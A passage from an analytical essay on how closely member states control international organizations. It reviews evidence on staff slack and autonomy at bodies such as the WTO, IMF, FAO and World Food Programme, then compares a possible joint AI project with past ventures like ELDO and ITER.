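The dispute over the WTO's Appellate Body is much harder to classify. WTO rules barred the body's seven judges from adding to or reducing what members had agreed to, but American governments have long complained that the judges did so anyway.

One of the most bitter disagreements concerned "zeroing", a way of calculating whether a foreign firm is dumping, or selling abroad for less than it charges at home. Suppose a firm charges $100 for a machine at home and exports one for $90 and another for $110. The average export price is $100, so there is no dumping on average. Under zeroing, the importing country counts the gap on the $110 sale as zero instead of letting it offset the $10 gap on the $90 sale. It then finds an average gap of $5 and can charge a matching duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against the practice. The United States replied that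 the treaty had left countries free to use it, and that the judges had created a rule the members never accepted.

Heldt and colleagues call the case typical slippage, but they also mention another interpretation, that the American government's preferences had changed and it wanted to paralyze the court. Both interpretations have some support. The complaints began well before Donald Trump took office, and in 2016 the Obama administration blocked the reappointment of a judge because of rulings it considered overreach. Several other members shared some of the American concerns. But the first Trump administration went further and blocked every appointment. In 2019 it also rejected a draft decision, worked out by a WTO mediator, that would have addressed many of the complaints. That December the court no longer had the three judges it needed to hear an appeal.

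Some 130 of the WTO's 166 members have since asked repeatedly to fill the seats. This is good evidence that most members want to keep the court, but it does not show that they approved of every ruling. A member can dislike the judges' reasoning on dumping and still want somewhere to take its disputes.

If the judges did overreach, the members had almost no way to correct them. A ruling took effect unless every member agreed to reject it, including the one that had just won. Three-quarters of the members could have adopted an official interpretation of the treaty, but they never used that power. The Appellate Body therefore comes closer to runaway autonomy than anything in the UN survey. But appointments also needed every member's consent, which allowed a single government to shut the court down by blocking them.

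### Does more control mean less slack?

Principal-agent theory usually assumes that the more closely members control staff, the less the staff will depart from members' wishes, which the theory calls agency slack. Jankauskas, Knill and Bayerlein (2024), in *More control–less agency slack?*, tested this on eight organizations and found that light control did not necessarily lead to slack, nor did tight control necessarily prevent it. Jankauskas's thesis contains an earlier version of the study, with detailed scores.

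The control and opportunism scores both run from 0 to 6. An organization gets a higher control score if, for example, its evaluators report to the members rather than to its head, its board meets often, members have a say in senior appointments, and donors earmark much of its money. The opportunism score comes from 131 interviews with staff and measures habits such as proposing new issues, recruiting allies outside the organization, working out what members will accept, and promoting the secretariat's own policies.

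| Organization | Control by members | Opportunism of staff |
|---|---|---|
| NATO | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| UN Environment Programme | 2.3 | 5 |
| UNHCR | 2.4 | 6 |
| WHO | 2.4 | 3 |
| FAO | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| ILO | 2.8 | 1 |
| International Organization for Migration | 3.7 | 4 |
| IMF | 4.9 | 5.5 |

The right-hand column does not fall as the middle one rises, as we would expect if control reduced opportunism. The correlation is positive, at about 0.3, and it disappears if the IMF is left out. Eight organizations are too few to establish much, but nothing in these figures supports the usual assumption.

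The IMF is the most striking case. Its board meets several times a week and has to be consulted about appointments down to division chief. Yet an official told the interviewers that staff sometimes deliberately give the board papers on major policy issues late, so that in an emergency the board has to follow management's approach. This is much better evidence of slack than a budget cut, because it describes what staff did and why. But it comes from one interview, and it also fits Stone's account of a staff that keeps most of the board uninformed, but not necessarily the United States.

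NATO's low control score is misleading. It partly reflects the council's practice of deciding by consensus, which the index treats as an obstacle to punishing staff. Heldt and colleagues cite earlier work by Cortell and Peterson, which found that NATO's members had deliberately left its staff very little room to act. Members that keep decisions for themselves have less need of controls, and their staff may look loyal mainly because they have few chances to act against members' wishes.

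The opportunism score also has a problem, because it measures initiative, and initiative is slack only if members object to it. UNHCR, the refugee agency, has the highest possible score, partly because its officials keep a low profile on a new idea until they are sure of members' support. That could equally be described as careful consultation. The paper uses the scores to predict how much slack to expect and leaves the study of actual outcomes to later research.

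Three organizations appear in both Jankauskas's study and the survey by Heldt and colleagues, and the findings differ for two of them. The survey classifies the ILO as a case of slack, while Jankauskas expects none from it and gives it the lowest opportunism score of the eight organizations studied. The FAO shows little slack in the survey but scores high on opportunism. The findings for the WHO are roughly consistent, with slack in the survey and a middling opportunism score. If researchers using different methods disagree about which secretariats are unruly, their estimates of how common the problem is deserve little weight.

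Jankauskas's thesis also describes a relationship at the World Food Programme that principal-agent theorists tend to consider unusual. Members trusted the administration enough to supervise it lightly and informally, and the administration tried to find solutions that suited all of them. This agrees with the survey, in which the Programme scored zero for slack although its departments had a great deal of authority and outsiders had wide access. This trust could be a result of good behavior as well as a cause, since members have little reason to tighten control over staff who have never let them down.

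### Energetic weak secretariats and cautious strong ones

Researchers who study "administrative styles" look at the working habits that staff develop over time, whatever the formal rules allow. An entrepreneurial secretariat looks for new problems and pushes its own solutions, while a servant-style one waits for requests and does as members ask. Jörgens, Kolleck and Well (2024), in *Means of Bureaucratic Influence*, report the styles of nine secretariats alongside their formal autonomy, measured by features such as permanent staff, research departments, the power to set agendas, and independent income.

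An organization's formal autonomy often did not match its staff's willingness to act against member states. UNHCR had little formal autonomy, and one of its officials said that it depended on money from some twenty countries. But its staff told interviewers that they were quite willing to clash with donors over the agency's mandate, and that they did much of this behind the scenes. The ILO, UNESCO and the OECD had more autonomy, but their staff deferred to member states. "We are the pen holders, we do as told," an ILO official said. The IMF was an exception, being both autonomous and entrepreneurial.

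None of the nine secretariats clearly combined low autonomy with a servant style. The chapter suggests that weak secretariats may become more active because they have to justify their existence to their members, while the ILO's staff feel secure enough not to bother. If so, underfunding an organization could make its staff more assertive. Nine cases cannot confirm this, though, and the combination may be missing because members close organizations that are both weak and passive.

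The autonomy index and the thesis's control index measure different things, so an organization can score high or low on both. The autonomy index mainly counts a secretariat's resources, while the control index counts the ways members can watch and punish it. The ILO and the IMF score high on autonomy, and both are among the three most tightly controlled organizations in the thesis. The IMF, for example, has excellent resources and a board that is always nearby. UNHCR scores low on both indexes because it is poor and its members do not supervise it very closely.

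An organization can therefore lack both money and supervision, and giving it more resources need not loosen member states' control. Researchers who use "autonomy" to mean both having resources and being free from supervision will disagree about whether the same organization is strong or weak, even if they agree on the facts.

### What a quiet record can hide

Even if better measures confirmed that staff rarely act against members' wishes, there would be three reasons to be cautious about giving staff more freedom.

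When staff keep to policies that members will tolerate, the record does not show whether they wanted those policies or chose them to avoid being overruled. Suppose policies lie on a line from 0 to 10, staff prefer 10, and members can and will overrule any policy beyond 6. Sensible staff will choose 6, and the members will never have to overrule them. The record would look the same if staff preferred 6 and the members had no power at all. If the members lost the ability to overrule, staff who prefer 10 would move to 10, and staff who prefer 6 would stay at 6.

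Jörgens and colleagues cite earlier findings that the European Commission has a great deal of formal autonomy but restricts itself to a more passive role because it anticipates control by member states. This motive is difficult to prove, because officials who hold back out of fear act much like those who think it proper to hold back.

Scholars have debated this question most thoroughly for the European Union's Court of Justice. Governments can overrule the Court's reading of an ordinary EU law by changing the law, often by a qualified majority and with the European Parliament's agreement. To overrule its reading of the treaties, they have to amend them, which requires every member's consent. They rarely do this, but after the Court ruled in 1990 that workplace pensions must treat men and women equally, they added a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty that limited the ruling's effect on pensions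 earned in earlier years.

Governments often send the Court written arguments in cases that interest them, so researchers have a rare record of what members wanted before the decision. In *Judicial Behavior under Political Constraints*, Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla (2008) found that the Court was more likely to favor a side when more governments supported it. They concluded that judges take account of the risk that governments will overrule or ignore them. Stone Sweet and Brunell (2012) re-examined the data and rejected this conclusion. They argued that the threat of overruling is not credible because governments can so rarely gather enough votes to do it.

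A good legal argument might also explain the correlation. If ten governments send briefs that make the same sound point, the judges may agree because the point is sound. One way to separate persuasion from fear of override is to compare cases by how many governments it would take to reverse the ruling, since a brief is no more persuasive when a majority can change the law than when all must agree. Larsson and Naurin (2016), in *Judicial Independence and Political Uncertainty*, concluded that the risk of override does affect the Court. On balance, this evidence suggests that the judges anticipate overrides to some extent, at least where governments could realistically act. If so, the small number of overrides is weak evidence of how independent the Court would be without the threat.

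Observed rates of slippage may also be misleading because states choose which tasks to delegate. Hawkins and colleagues expect states to delegate less when they disagree more, or when an organization's voting rules do not reflect the members' real power. States would then grant wide autonomy mostly where it is safe. Suppose states could delegate 100 tasks, and staff with wide freedom have a 5 percent chance of serious slippage on 80 of them and a 40 percent chance on the other 20. If states grant wide freedom only on the 80 safer tasks, a researcher will observe a rate of 5 percent. A government that relied on this figure to delegate one of the other 20 would underestimate the risk by a factor of eight.

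States sometimes misjudge which powers are safe to delegate, and founders cannot foresee everything an organization will do. The WTO's members gave its judges binding powers over very large commercial interests, and at least one member came to regret it. But states usually avoid delegations they consider risky, so the average record should look safer than those delegations would be.

The worst cases may also be too rare to show up in small samples. If one organization in fifty had a runaway secretariat, a random sample of sixteen would include none of them 72 percent of the time. Even if the rate were one in ten, the sample would miss them all 19 percent of the time. The existing samples are also not random. They consist mostly of UN bodies and include no international courts and no central bank with power over several countries. States have given such courts and banks the most independence,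 so they are the first places to look for a runaway.

None of this is evidence that runaway autonomy is common. Someone convinced that it is could explain away any record of obedience by saying that the staff were afraid, the task was safe, or the sample was too small. These three arguments are useful only because they lead to predictions that can be tested. For instance, if staff are obeying out of fear, their behavior should change when the members' ability to punish them changes.

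### What would settle it

A better study would sample decisions rather than organizations, and choose them at random so that scandals did not dominate. For each decision, researchers would need votes, instructions or minutes showing what the members wanted before the staff acted. They could then apply the organization's own voting rule to determine whether the members as a group objected or only one of them did. This check alone would have excluded UNESCO's admission of Palestine from the list of slippage.

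Researchers would also need the earlier drafts, including proposals that staff abandoned, to see whether policy had moved toward the staff's preferences or some member's. Where members objected, the study should record how many wanted a reversal, whether they got one and how long it took. Without this information, a count of cases cannot separate ordinary slack from runaway autonomy. Some of the material is already available. The IMF, for example, opens its board's minutes to researchers after a few years.

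Changes in voting rules offer the best test of anticipatory obedience. Over several decades, EU governments moved one field of law after another from unanimity to qualified majority voting, which made the Court easier to overrule in those fields. If the Court had been holding back for fear of being overruled, then after each change its rulings in that field should have moved closer to what most governments wanted, while its rulings in other fields stayed much the same.

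## Whether autonomy harms or improves performance

If runaway staff were the main problem with international organizations, those whose staff have the most autonomy should perform worst. Vaubel's argument suggests they would, because unsupervised officials can hire more people than the job needs. But scholars who worried about uncontrolled staff had mostly studied one organization at a time, so nobody knew whether the pattern held across many organizations.

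In *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), Lall compared 53 international organizations and found that the governments funding them rated their work more highly where staff had more freedom in practice. How much freedom staff had under the written rules made little difference.

### Why states might be the ones who misbehave

Moral hazard is the temptation to behave badly when someone else will bear much of the loss, as when a driver with full insurance parks carelessly. Lall looks for it in the principal rather than in the agent, where writers on delegation usually look.

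Lall accepts that officials want bigger budgets and more influence. But a good way to get either is to run an organization that donors consider effective. Many officials also took the job because they believe in the organization's purpose, or came to believe in it while working there.

States have good reasons to want an organization to succeed when they found it, but those reasons can weaken later. Suppose ten countries set up a grain reserve for famines. None knows who will need it, so all want it to release grain quickly. Five years later there is a famine in one member country, and releasing grain would cost the largest exporter $30 million in lost sales. A working reserve is worth $10 million to the exporter, and a release would be worth $200 million to the other nine members combined. If the exporter can block the release, it will. Blocking it leaves the exporter $20 million better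 off and the ten members together $180 million worse off.

Governments have a similar problem with inflation, because they promise stable prices and are then tempted to break the promise. Many therefore let an independent central bank set interest rates. Lall argues that states can't protect an international organization as reliably by writing independence into its treaty, because no higher authority will enforce the treaty against them. Breaking the rules does damage a state's reputation. But founders can't foresee which of their interests an organization will threaten, so they often give it more independence than they later find tolerable. Amending the rules usually takes a supermajority, so ignoring them can be easier.

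According to Lall, two things protect staff autonomy better than a treaty does. One is a network of partners, such as charities and companies, that have a stake in the organization's work and will lobby governments on its behalf. The other is technical work that government delegates find hard to second-guess. Vaubel also thinks members know too little to control the staff, but he regards their ignorance as the cause of the trouble. They disagree mostly about what officials would do with their freedom.

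"The principal's moral hazard" is a slightly misleading name for Lall's idea, because the grain example is a case of state capture, in which a single member overrides what the group wants. Protecting staff from one member is different from protecting them from all the members at once.

### Six questions about freedom

Lall measured de facto autonomy with an index that adds up six items, each worth up to one point:

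- whether the permanent staff propose new policies
- whether they draft the annual budget
- whether they prepare the agenda for the governing bodies
- how the governing bodies usually decide, with a full point for majority voting, half for a supermajority and none for unanimity
- how much of the organization's donated money comes from donors other than states
- how much of its total income it earns itself, for example from fees or investments

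The answers to the first four items came from a survey of the heads of all 53 organizations between September 2013 and January 2015, and the income figures came from financial statements. An organization gets 3.5 points before its income is counted if its staff do all three jobs, its assembly votes by majority, and its board requires unanimity. For de jure autonomy, Lall scored the same six items from each organization's charter and rules of procedure.

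Lall measured performance using assessments that five donor governments published between 2008 and 2013. Britain and Australia each rated 41 of the 53 organizations, the Netherlands 31, Sweden 23 and Denmark 17. The British and Australian assessors marked each organization on results, contribution to international goals, attention to cost, financial management, openness and strategic management. Lall combined each government's marks into one score, except Denmark's, which was already a single mark.

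### What the ratings show

For the main comparison, Lall averaged the available scores for each organization on a scale from 0 to 1. Each extra point of de facto autonomy was associated with a rating about 0.11 higher, after allowing for the organization's age, its staff numbers and whether it had field offices. For example, if an organization whose member states draft the budget scores 0.50, we would expect an otherwise identical one whose staff draft it to score about 0.61. The margin of error on the 0.11 estimate is wide, from roughly 0.05 to 0.17. Autonomy and the other three factors together account for only 22 percent of the differences in ratings.

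Lall also tested each government's ratings separately. The relationship was positive for all five governments, and for all but Denmark it was strong enough that chance would produce it less than one time in a hundred. The result for the average rating was also clear. These results are not independent confirmations, because the average combines the five governments' ratings and the governments often rated the same organizations.

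De jure autonomy did not clearly predict better ratings in any of the six tests. In the combined test, each extra point of autonomy was associated with a rating 0.018 higher, with a margin of error from about -0.03 to 0.06, so a small benefit is still possible.

The two kinds of autonomy have a correlation of 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. An organization's rules therefore account for about an eighth of the variation in how free its staff are. In roughly a third of the organizations, the two scores differ by two points or more after rounding. Lall reports that the correlation is not statistically significant, though by the usual test a correlation of that size among 53 cases would be.

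Some of the gap between rules and practice comes from the scoring. On the two income items, Lall gave a full point of de jure autonomy to an organization whose rules allow it to earn money or accept private gifts, but based the de facto score on the share of income it got that way. An organization that may sell its publications but makes little from them will have a high de jure score but a low de facto score, even if every member state has followed the rules. The figures therefore probably exaggerate how often states ignore the rules they agreed to.

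### When the funders do the marking

All five governments that supplied the ratings are rich donors. If each had favored the organizations that served its own interests, their ratings should have disagreed. Lall found that each government's ratings had an average correlation of 0.49 with the other governments' ratings and 0.44 with surveys that include people in developing countries. Both correlations are moderate, and both are higher partly because all five governments had drawn on earlier rounds of the same surveys, which a donor network called MOPAN runs.

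Donors might mark down organizations that defy them. That bias would strengthen Lall's result, because it would make good ratings harder to find among the freest organizations. A bias toward development banks would weaken it. In the updated rankings in *Making International Institutions Work* (Lall 2023), four of the seven best-rated bodies are development banks or parts of one: the World Bank, its private-sector arm, the Asian Development Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. Six of the seven worst-rated belong to the UN. The banks earn their own income, which raises their autonomy score, but rich donors may like them partly because weighted voting gives those donors more control.

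In the 2017 article, Lall found that the result held after controlling for the organizations' subject areas and for inequality of power among their members. These checks make it less likely that the bias toward banks explains the whole result, but they do not directly compare banks with other bodies.

### Two food agencies in Rome

Lall best illustrates how states can hold an organization back by comparing the FAO with the World Food Programme. Both are in Rome and work on food security. Nearly every country belongs to both, and each had about 4,000 full-time staff. Both have rules that give staff a great deal of independence. Yet donors rated the World Food Programme among the best organizations and the FAO among the worst. Lall's figures, which end in 2013, show that the two worked differently in practice.

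| | FAO | World Food Programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the main plans and the budget | Committees of state delegates | Staff |
| How the governing bodies decide | Almost always by consensus | Typically by consensus, but often by majority on sensitive matters |
| Donations from outside governments | 12 percent | 15 percent |
| Income the agency earns itself | 3 percent | 5 percent |
| Partners' spending compared with the agency's | 7 times | 82 times |
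| Administrative costs as a share of spending | About 20 percent | 7 percent |

In 1946 the FAO's staff proposed a World Food Board, with a global reserve for emergencies. The large food exporters, above all the United States, vetoed it because they feared it would lower prices. In 1954 they persuaded the FAO's council to endorse guidelines against food aid that replaced commercial imports, though critics said this defeated the purpose of the aid. By the 1970s developing countries made up much more of the membership and wanted more aid and more work in the field. From 1980, rich countries responded by cutting, delaying and withholding their contributions. A senior FAO official told Lall that member states did not do what the rules said.

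States were less successful at interfering with the World Food Programme. During the Cold War its staff won approval for projects in Cuba, Ethiopia, Nicaragua and Vietnam, despite informal opposition from the United States, the Programme's largest donor. Buying food aid in donor countries also benefited the United States by giving its farmers an outlet for their surpluses. The Programme nevertheless moved to buying food near where people needed it, helped by charities such as CARE and Save the Children, which lobbied in Washington. By the time of Lall's study, local and regional purchases made up more than three-quarters of its food. Other researchers have found that its aid follows recipients' needs and has little to do with donors' political interests.

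In most of the Cold War cases, the United States let the consensus stand because it expected to lose a majority vote. The staff were therefore free of their largest donor's control because enough other members supported them. A secretariat that escapes one member's control with the help of the membership as a group is nearly the opposite of a runaway one.

The survey of slack in UN bodies described earlier did not count the FAO or the World Food Programme as a case of it, so it is hard to blame the FAO's poor ratings on disobedient staff. But the two agencies do very different jobs. The World Food Programme delivers food and can count the people it feeds. The FAO is supposed to help end hunger, which depends on wars, harvests and economic growth. Lall points out that the number of undernourished people in the world had hardly changed in forty years, but no agency that mainly gathers data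 and gives advice could have changed it much. Administrative costs are also a poor comparison, because the World Food Programme's large spending on food and shipping makes its overheads look small.

Funding explains little of the difference in the agencies' freedom, since neither got much money from non-government sources. The FAO collects dues, while the World Food Programme relies on voluntary contributions, most of which donors earmark. If an organization's freedom depended mainly on flexible funding, the FAO would have more freedom than the World Food Programme.

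### Does good work earn freedom?

States may leave an organization alone because it is doing well. In that case, autonomy would be correlated with good ratings even if it did nothing to improve performance. This is hard to rule out with Lall's data because the survey of autonomy began in September 2013, after the governments had published their ratings.

Lall tried to separate cause from effect by looking for something that makes an organization freer but does not otherwise improve its work. Lall used technical complexity, measured in one test by whether staff do their own research and in another by how many senior managers have a graduate qualification in the organization's field. Organizations that were freer because their work was technical still got better ratings, which suggests that freedom improves performance.

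Lall's argument works only if expertise has no direct effect on performance. Lall acknowledges that nobody can verify this assumption, and it seems unlikely to hold. A health agency run by people trained in medicine will probably design better programs even if states interfere with it constantly. The same problem arises with the food agencies. In 2011 only one of the FAO's senior managers had a graduate qualification in agriculture or public health, while more than half of the World Food Programme's had one in engineering or business administration, which suits an agency that runs ships and warehouses. The World Food Programme's managers may simply have been better prepared for their jobs.

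The 2023 book draws on more evidence, covering 54 institutions and six sets of donor evaluations published by the end of 2018, including MOPAN's. It adds a third Rome-based agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), which lends to poor farming regions. Among the 54, IFAD ranked ninth, the World Food Programme 11th and the FAO 44th. Another chapter compares four health bodies: the WHO, UNAIDS, the Global Fund and Gavi, which finances vaccines.

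Lall also uses simultaneous equations in the book to estimate how autonomy and performance affect each other. This is a more direct attempt to deal with reverse causation, but it still needs at least one factor that changes autonomy without directly changing performance, and statistics alone cannot prove that such a factor exists.

Lall's book says staff gain their freedom through "alliances and stealth", where stealth means doing work that governments find hard to monitor. This will alarm anyone who fears runaway secretariats. Lall answers that autonomy and accountability can go together, and reports that effective organizations tend to have stronger accountability mechanisms. This is plausible, since an agency can choose which villages to feed without asking governments and still publish its accounts and investigate complaints. But some donor ratings already include marks for openness and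 accountability, so researchers need to remove those marks before checking whether accountable organizations perform better.

In a review that Lall's publisher quotes, Felicity Vabulas welcomes the book's reminder that many institutions have succeeded in important tasks. In a review essay, the political scientist Edward Mansfield asks why governments and others so often keep supporting organizations that perform badly. He also notes that organizations that perform well can have harmful side effects that nobody anticipated. An agency could therefore get excellent ratings for meeting its goals while harming people outside its programs.

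### What close supervision does to projects

In *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (2019), the political scientist Dan Honig examined whether aid agencies under tighter political constraints at home do worse work abroad. Using data on more than 14,000 projects by nine agencies, Honig found that projects tended to do worse in less predictable countries, and that the decline was steeper for the more constrained agencies.

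Suppose an agency has promised its legislature that it will train 500 nurses in a province. Halfway through, fighting breaks out and most of the trained nurses leave. A field officer who is free to change the plan might spend the rest of the money on mobile clinics. An officer who has to report the number of nurses trained each quarter will probably keep training them. In a stable province, the reporting would do much less harm because the original plan would still make sense.

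Honig's result agrees with Lall's, but it concerns a different kind of freedom, that of field staff to adapt a project. A headquarters could deny its field staff that freedom while being quite independent of governments itself. Several of the nine agencies also belong to a single government, so the constraint does not always come from disagreement among member states.

Earmarking allows a similar test within a single organization, because only some of its projects use money with conditions attached. Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, examined 7,571 projects that the World Bank and four other development lenders approved between 1990 and 2020. They expected earmarked projects to do worse because staff must spend time raising the money and reporting to each donor.

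The World Bank's internal evaluators grade the Bank's own work on each project from 1 to 6. Heinzel and colleagues found that earmarked projects scored 0.06 points lower on average, after allowing for differences between countries, sectors and years, which is equivalent to six projects in every hundred dropping by one grade. The difference in supervision costs was much larger, with earmarked projects costing about 50% more to supervise than comparable projects.

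Donors may earmark money for projects that would have done badly anyway. To allow for this, Heinzel and colleagues made use of the fact that some types of World Bank loan attract much more earmarked money than others, and they still found lower grades and higher costs for earmarked projects. But the lower grades are clear only at the World Bank and the African Development Bank, and they measure how well the lender did its job. Earmarking made no clear difference to whether projects achieved their goals.

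Reinsberg and Siauwijaya (2024), in *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?*, found much the same for whole organizations. Using 64 MOPAN assessments of 32 organizations, they assessed how well an organization runs itself separately from the results it achieves. A larger share of earmarked money was associated with worse management but not worse results. The burden on management is plausible, given that in 2016 the WHO prepared 2,301 interim and 699 final reports for individual donors, more than eight a day.

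Reinsberg (2023) interviewed officials at the three Rome agencies that Lall compares in the book and read more than thirty of their evaluation reports. Earmarked money let the agencies reach more people, but with projects that were less relevant to those people and less likely to last. It also complicated planning and made the agencies less willing to cooperate with one another. The extra money pays for more work, but the conditions attached to it make some of that work worse, which helps to explain why researchers find clear drawbacks but no clear loss of results. Without the conditions, donors might not have given the money.

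There is fairly good evidence that close control by individual donors is expensive. That evidence applies less to control by the members as a group, because a board that sets one budget and asks for one annual report imposes far less paperwork than dozens of donors with their own forms.

### Freedom that members allow

Lall's findings are strong evidence against the claim that staff generally misuse ordinary freedom. If they did, we would not expect organizations whose staff draft the budget and set the agenda to get better ratings from the governments that fund them. The findings are much weaker evidence against the fear of a secretariat that members cannot correct, because none of the six items in the index measures whether members could reverse what the staff did. Staff who draft a budget, for example, still need members to approve it.

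The index's majority-voting component may even measure autonomy backwards. Lall gives an organization no points on it if members decide by unanimity, because any state can then block what the staff propose. But unanimity also makes it harder for members to reverse what the staff have already done, as it did with the rulings of the WTO's judges. An organization whose staff can act without prior approval, and whose members can reverse them only unanimously, would be unusually close to runaway autonomy, yet it would lose a point for autonomy.

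The sample also covers a narrow range of organizations. More than three-quarters of the 53 work on economic development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or public health. Most offer money, services or advice, which governments can often refuse. Staff have more power to abuse in organizations that can punish states or make decisions binding on them. Donors also assess the bodies they fund, so the sample leaves out organizations that states distrusted and therefore kept weak or closed.

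International organizations could perform better with moderate autonomy than with either very little or near-total independence. Lall's data support the benefit of more autonomy within the range that states have allowed, but they cannot be used to determine where harm would start.

### What would settle it

A convincing test would follow the same organizations as their staff gain or lose freedom. If Lall is right, performance should improve after staff take over the agenda or a board starts voting by majority, and it should not have been improving before. Researchers would have to repeat the autonomy survey every few years and compare its results with later performance ratings. They would also need ratings from the people an organization serves, and measures that do not depend on a donor's opinion, such as vaccination rates.

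Sweden and Belgium have adopted policies to limit their earmarked gifts, which could help show how earmarking affects performance. Organizations that rely heavily on those two countries should spend less on reporting than similar organizations with other donors, and if Lall's argument extends to money, their results should improve too. The WHO's planned increases in dues might have offered another test, but the American withdrawal cut its income at the same time, so it would be hard to tell what effect the more flexible money had.

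To test the fear of runaway staff, researchers should also record how many members it would take to reverse a staff decision. If freer organizations perform better only where members can easily correct them, then autonomy improves performance partly because members can correct staff. If they perform just as well where correction is nearly impossible, Lall's argument would hold in the cases that most worry its critics.

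## Which past organizations a joint AI project would resemble

Most of the organizations in Lall's study hand out money, services or advice, and the surveys of slack cover mainly UN bodies, but a joint AI project would have to build something. Whether we should expect it to end up weak, captured or out of control therefore depends partly on the reference class, the set of past organizations we compare it with. That set gives us a prior, the probability we assign to each outcome before looking at the project itself.

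No past organization is a close match. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, noted that no international body was running a frontier AI effort and no national government was publicly known to be running one.

UN agencies and aid bodies may be misleading comparisons because their members, work and property differ so much from those of a joint AI project. Few states could afford to join such a project. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected that training a single frontier system would soon cost tens of billions of dollars, and that the data center for the largest system of 2030 would require hundreds of billions in investment. The forecast assumes computing power will keep driving progress, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms would weaken the case for a joint project. But if the members are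 few and rich, each pays a large share, and Vaubel's free-rider problem mostly disappears.

A shortage of money also affects aid agencies and technology projects differently. A food agency with half its budget can still feed roughly half as many people, but a project that can pay for only half a rocket cannot launch anything. Members of a refugee agency do not compete to take its methods home, whereas members of an AI project would want the system, the know-how and the contracts, and might want to keep them from one another.

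Five earlier projects share at least some of these features: the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), the fusion project ITER, Euratom, CERN and Intelsat.

### A rocket in three national pieces

In April 1960 Britain cancelled Blue Streak, a nuclear missile on which it had spent some £60 million, because an enemy could too easily destroy it before launch. Krige's *The launch of ELDO* (1993) recounts how ministers then looked for European partners to turn it into a satellite launcher, while Britain was negotiating to enter the Common Market. Six European states and Australia signed ELDO's convention in 1962. Britain would build the first stage of the rocket, France the second, West Germany the third and Italy a test satellite, at an estimated total cost of £70 million.

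ELDO's secretariat had almost no control over contracts or spending. According to *The history of ELDO. Part 1* (De Maria, 1993), the convention let each government place the contracts for its own part of the work and charge them to the organization. The secretariat could sign a contract only if that country's government agreed. In 1964 the finance committee could do little more than add up the figures that governments sent in. The total, including an allowance for technical trouble, had already doubled.

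Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist who had helped found CERN, warned in 1961 that stages from different countries would obviously be hard to fit together, and that the rocket would be obsolete by the time it flew.

Britain was paying 38.79 percent of ELDO's costs. By March 1966 ELDO had spent about £80 million, of which Britain had paid £31 million, according to Hansard (1966), the record of the British parliament. The other members had just overruled British objections to the rising budget, so Britain threatened to leave. *A History of the European Space Agency* (Krige and Russo, 2000) describes the settlement that July. Britain's share fell to 27 percent, which saved it up to £14 million on future spending, and each member was to receive industrial work worth at least 80 percent of what it paid. The estimate for the whole program was now £225 million, more than three times the original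 estimate.

The members avoided another dispute for about two years. By 1968 ELDO was spending roughly £38 million a year, and Britain had decided to make no further commitments (Hansard 1968). In December Britain and Italy declared themselves "not interested" in a revised plan, as the convention allowed, and refused to vote the 1969 budget. ELDO had to release its money one month at a time until the following April, when Belgium, France, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to cover the shortfall.

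In November 1971 ELDO's improved rocket, Europa II, exploded about two and a half minutes after takeoff. Investigators blamed the way the parts fitted together more than the parts themselves, according to Inventing Europe's *Europe goes up with a bang*. Krige, in *Politicians, Experts and Industrialists in the Launch of ELDO* (1993), cites an eyewitness who recalled that each stage arrived at the launch site with its own national team and monitoring software. ELDO never put a satellite into orbit, and its members decided to close it in 1973.

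ELDO was weak because it lacked authority, even in years when it had plenty of money. Its costs more than tripled, but the spending was done by national ministries and their contractors, not by a runaway bureaucracy. The secretariat had no power to stop them.

ELDO was also partly captured. No single state ran it, but several used it to support their own firms, which made the rocket worse. Amaldi called the project a "friendly contribution" by Italy to British and French industry. In 1966 the Dutch minister complained that Britain was preparing to leave now that its own stage worked, while the Netherlands had gained very little.

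Krige argues that the explosions were only part of the reason ELDO closed. France had decided to lead the development of a new launcher, Ariane, and the United States had dropped a plan to build a space vehicle with Europe that ELDO would have worked on. The new European Space Agency took over ELDO's functions. The French space agency was in charge of Ariane, and France paid most of the bill. Europe got its rocket, which first flew successfully in December 1979, by giving one country the authority that ELDO's secretariat had lacked.

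### ITER's parts and its schedule

ITER is an experimental reactor in southern France that is meant to show that nuclear fusion can release much more energy than it takes to heat the fuel. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it in 2006. The EU pays about 45 percent of the construction costs, and the others pay about 9 percent each. The most important decisions, including the choice of director-general, must be unanimous.

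Members contribute roughly nine-tenths of their share as finished parts. Each member has a domestic agency that buys these parts, usually from that member's own companies. The members also split some components so that more than one country would learn to make them. Europe and South Korea, for example, each make sections of the steel vessel that will hold the hot fuel.

In 2006 the members expected construction to take about ten years and cost about €5 billion. In 2024 ITER's management presented a schedule in which research begins in 2034 and experiments with the intended fusion fuel begin in 2039. Management estimated that this latest delay would add €5 billion to a total cost that was already around €20 billion. Nobody knows the exact figure, because each member keeps its own accounts for the parts it supplies. The US Department of Energy estimated the total at $65 billion in 2018, a figure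 ITER's management disputed.

ITER's central staff had too little control over the parts, as at ELDO. A management assessment in 2013 criticized slow decisions and unclear authority, and the director-general who took over in 2015 insisted on more power and a reserve fund. Even so, ITER found that the edges of some vessel sections did not match well enough for workers to weld them as planned, and that pipes on the heat shields had cracked. ITER was also sometimes short of money. For 2008, the American administration asked Congress for $160 million for ITER, and Congress provided less than $11 million.

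National projects can also go far over budget, so ITER's cost overruns do not prove that its international structure was at fault. The United States began the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, largely on its own. Its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion, and Congress cancelled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. ITER's badly matched parts and disputes over authority are better evidence about the effects of its structure than its final cost is.

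Repeated delays could also conceal slippage, where staff pursue their own aims over those of the members. Managers who want a project to survive have a reason to promise early results, and the ITER schedule adopted in 2016 set a first test for 2025 at the latest. If staff knew that this was impossible and kept it from the members, they were putting the project's survival ahead of the members' right to decide. But outsiders would find it hard to tell this from an honest mistake about a machine that nobody has built before.

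### Euratom owned the plutonium

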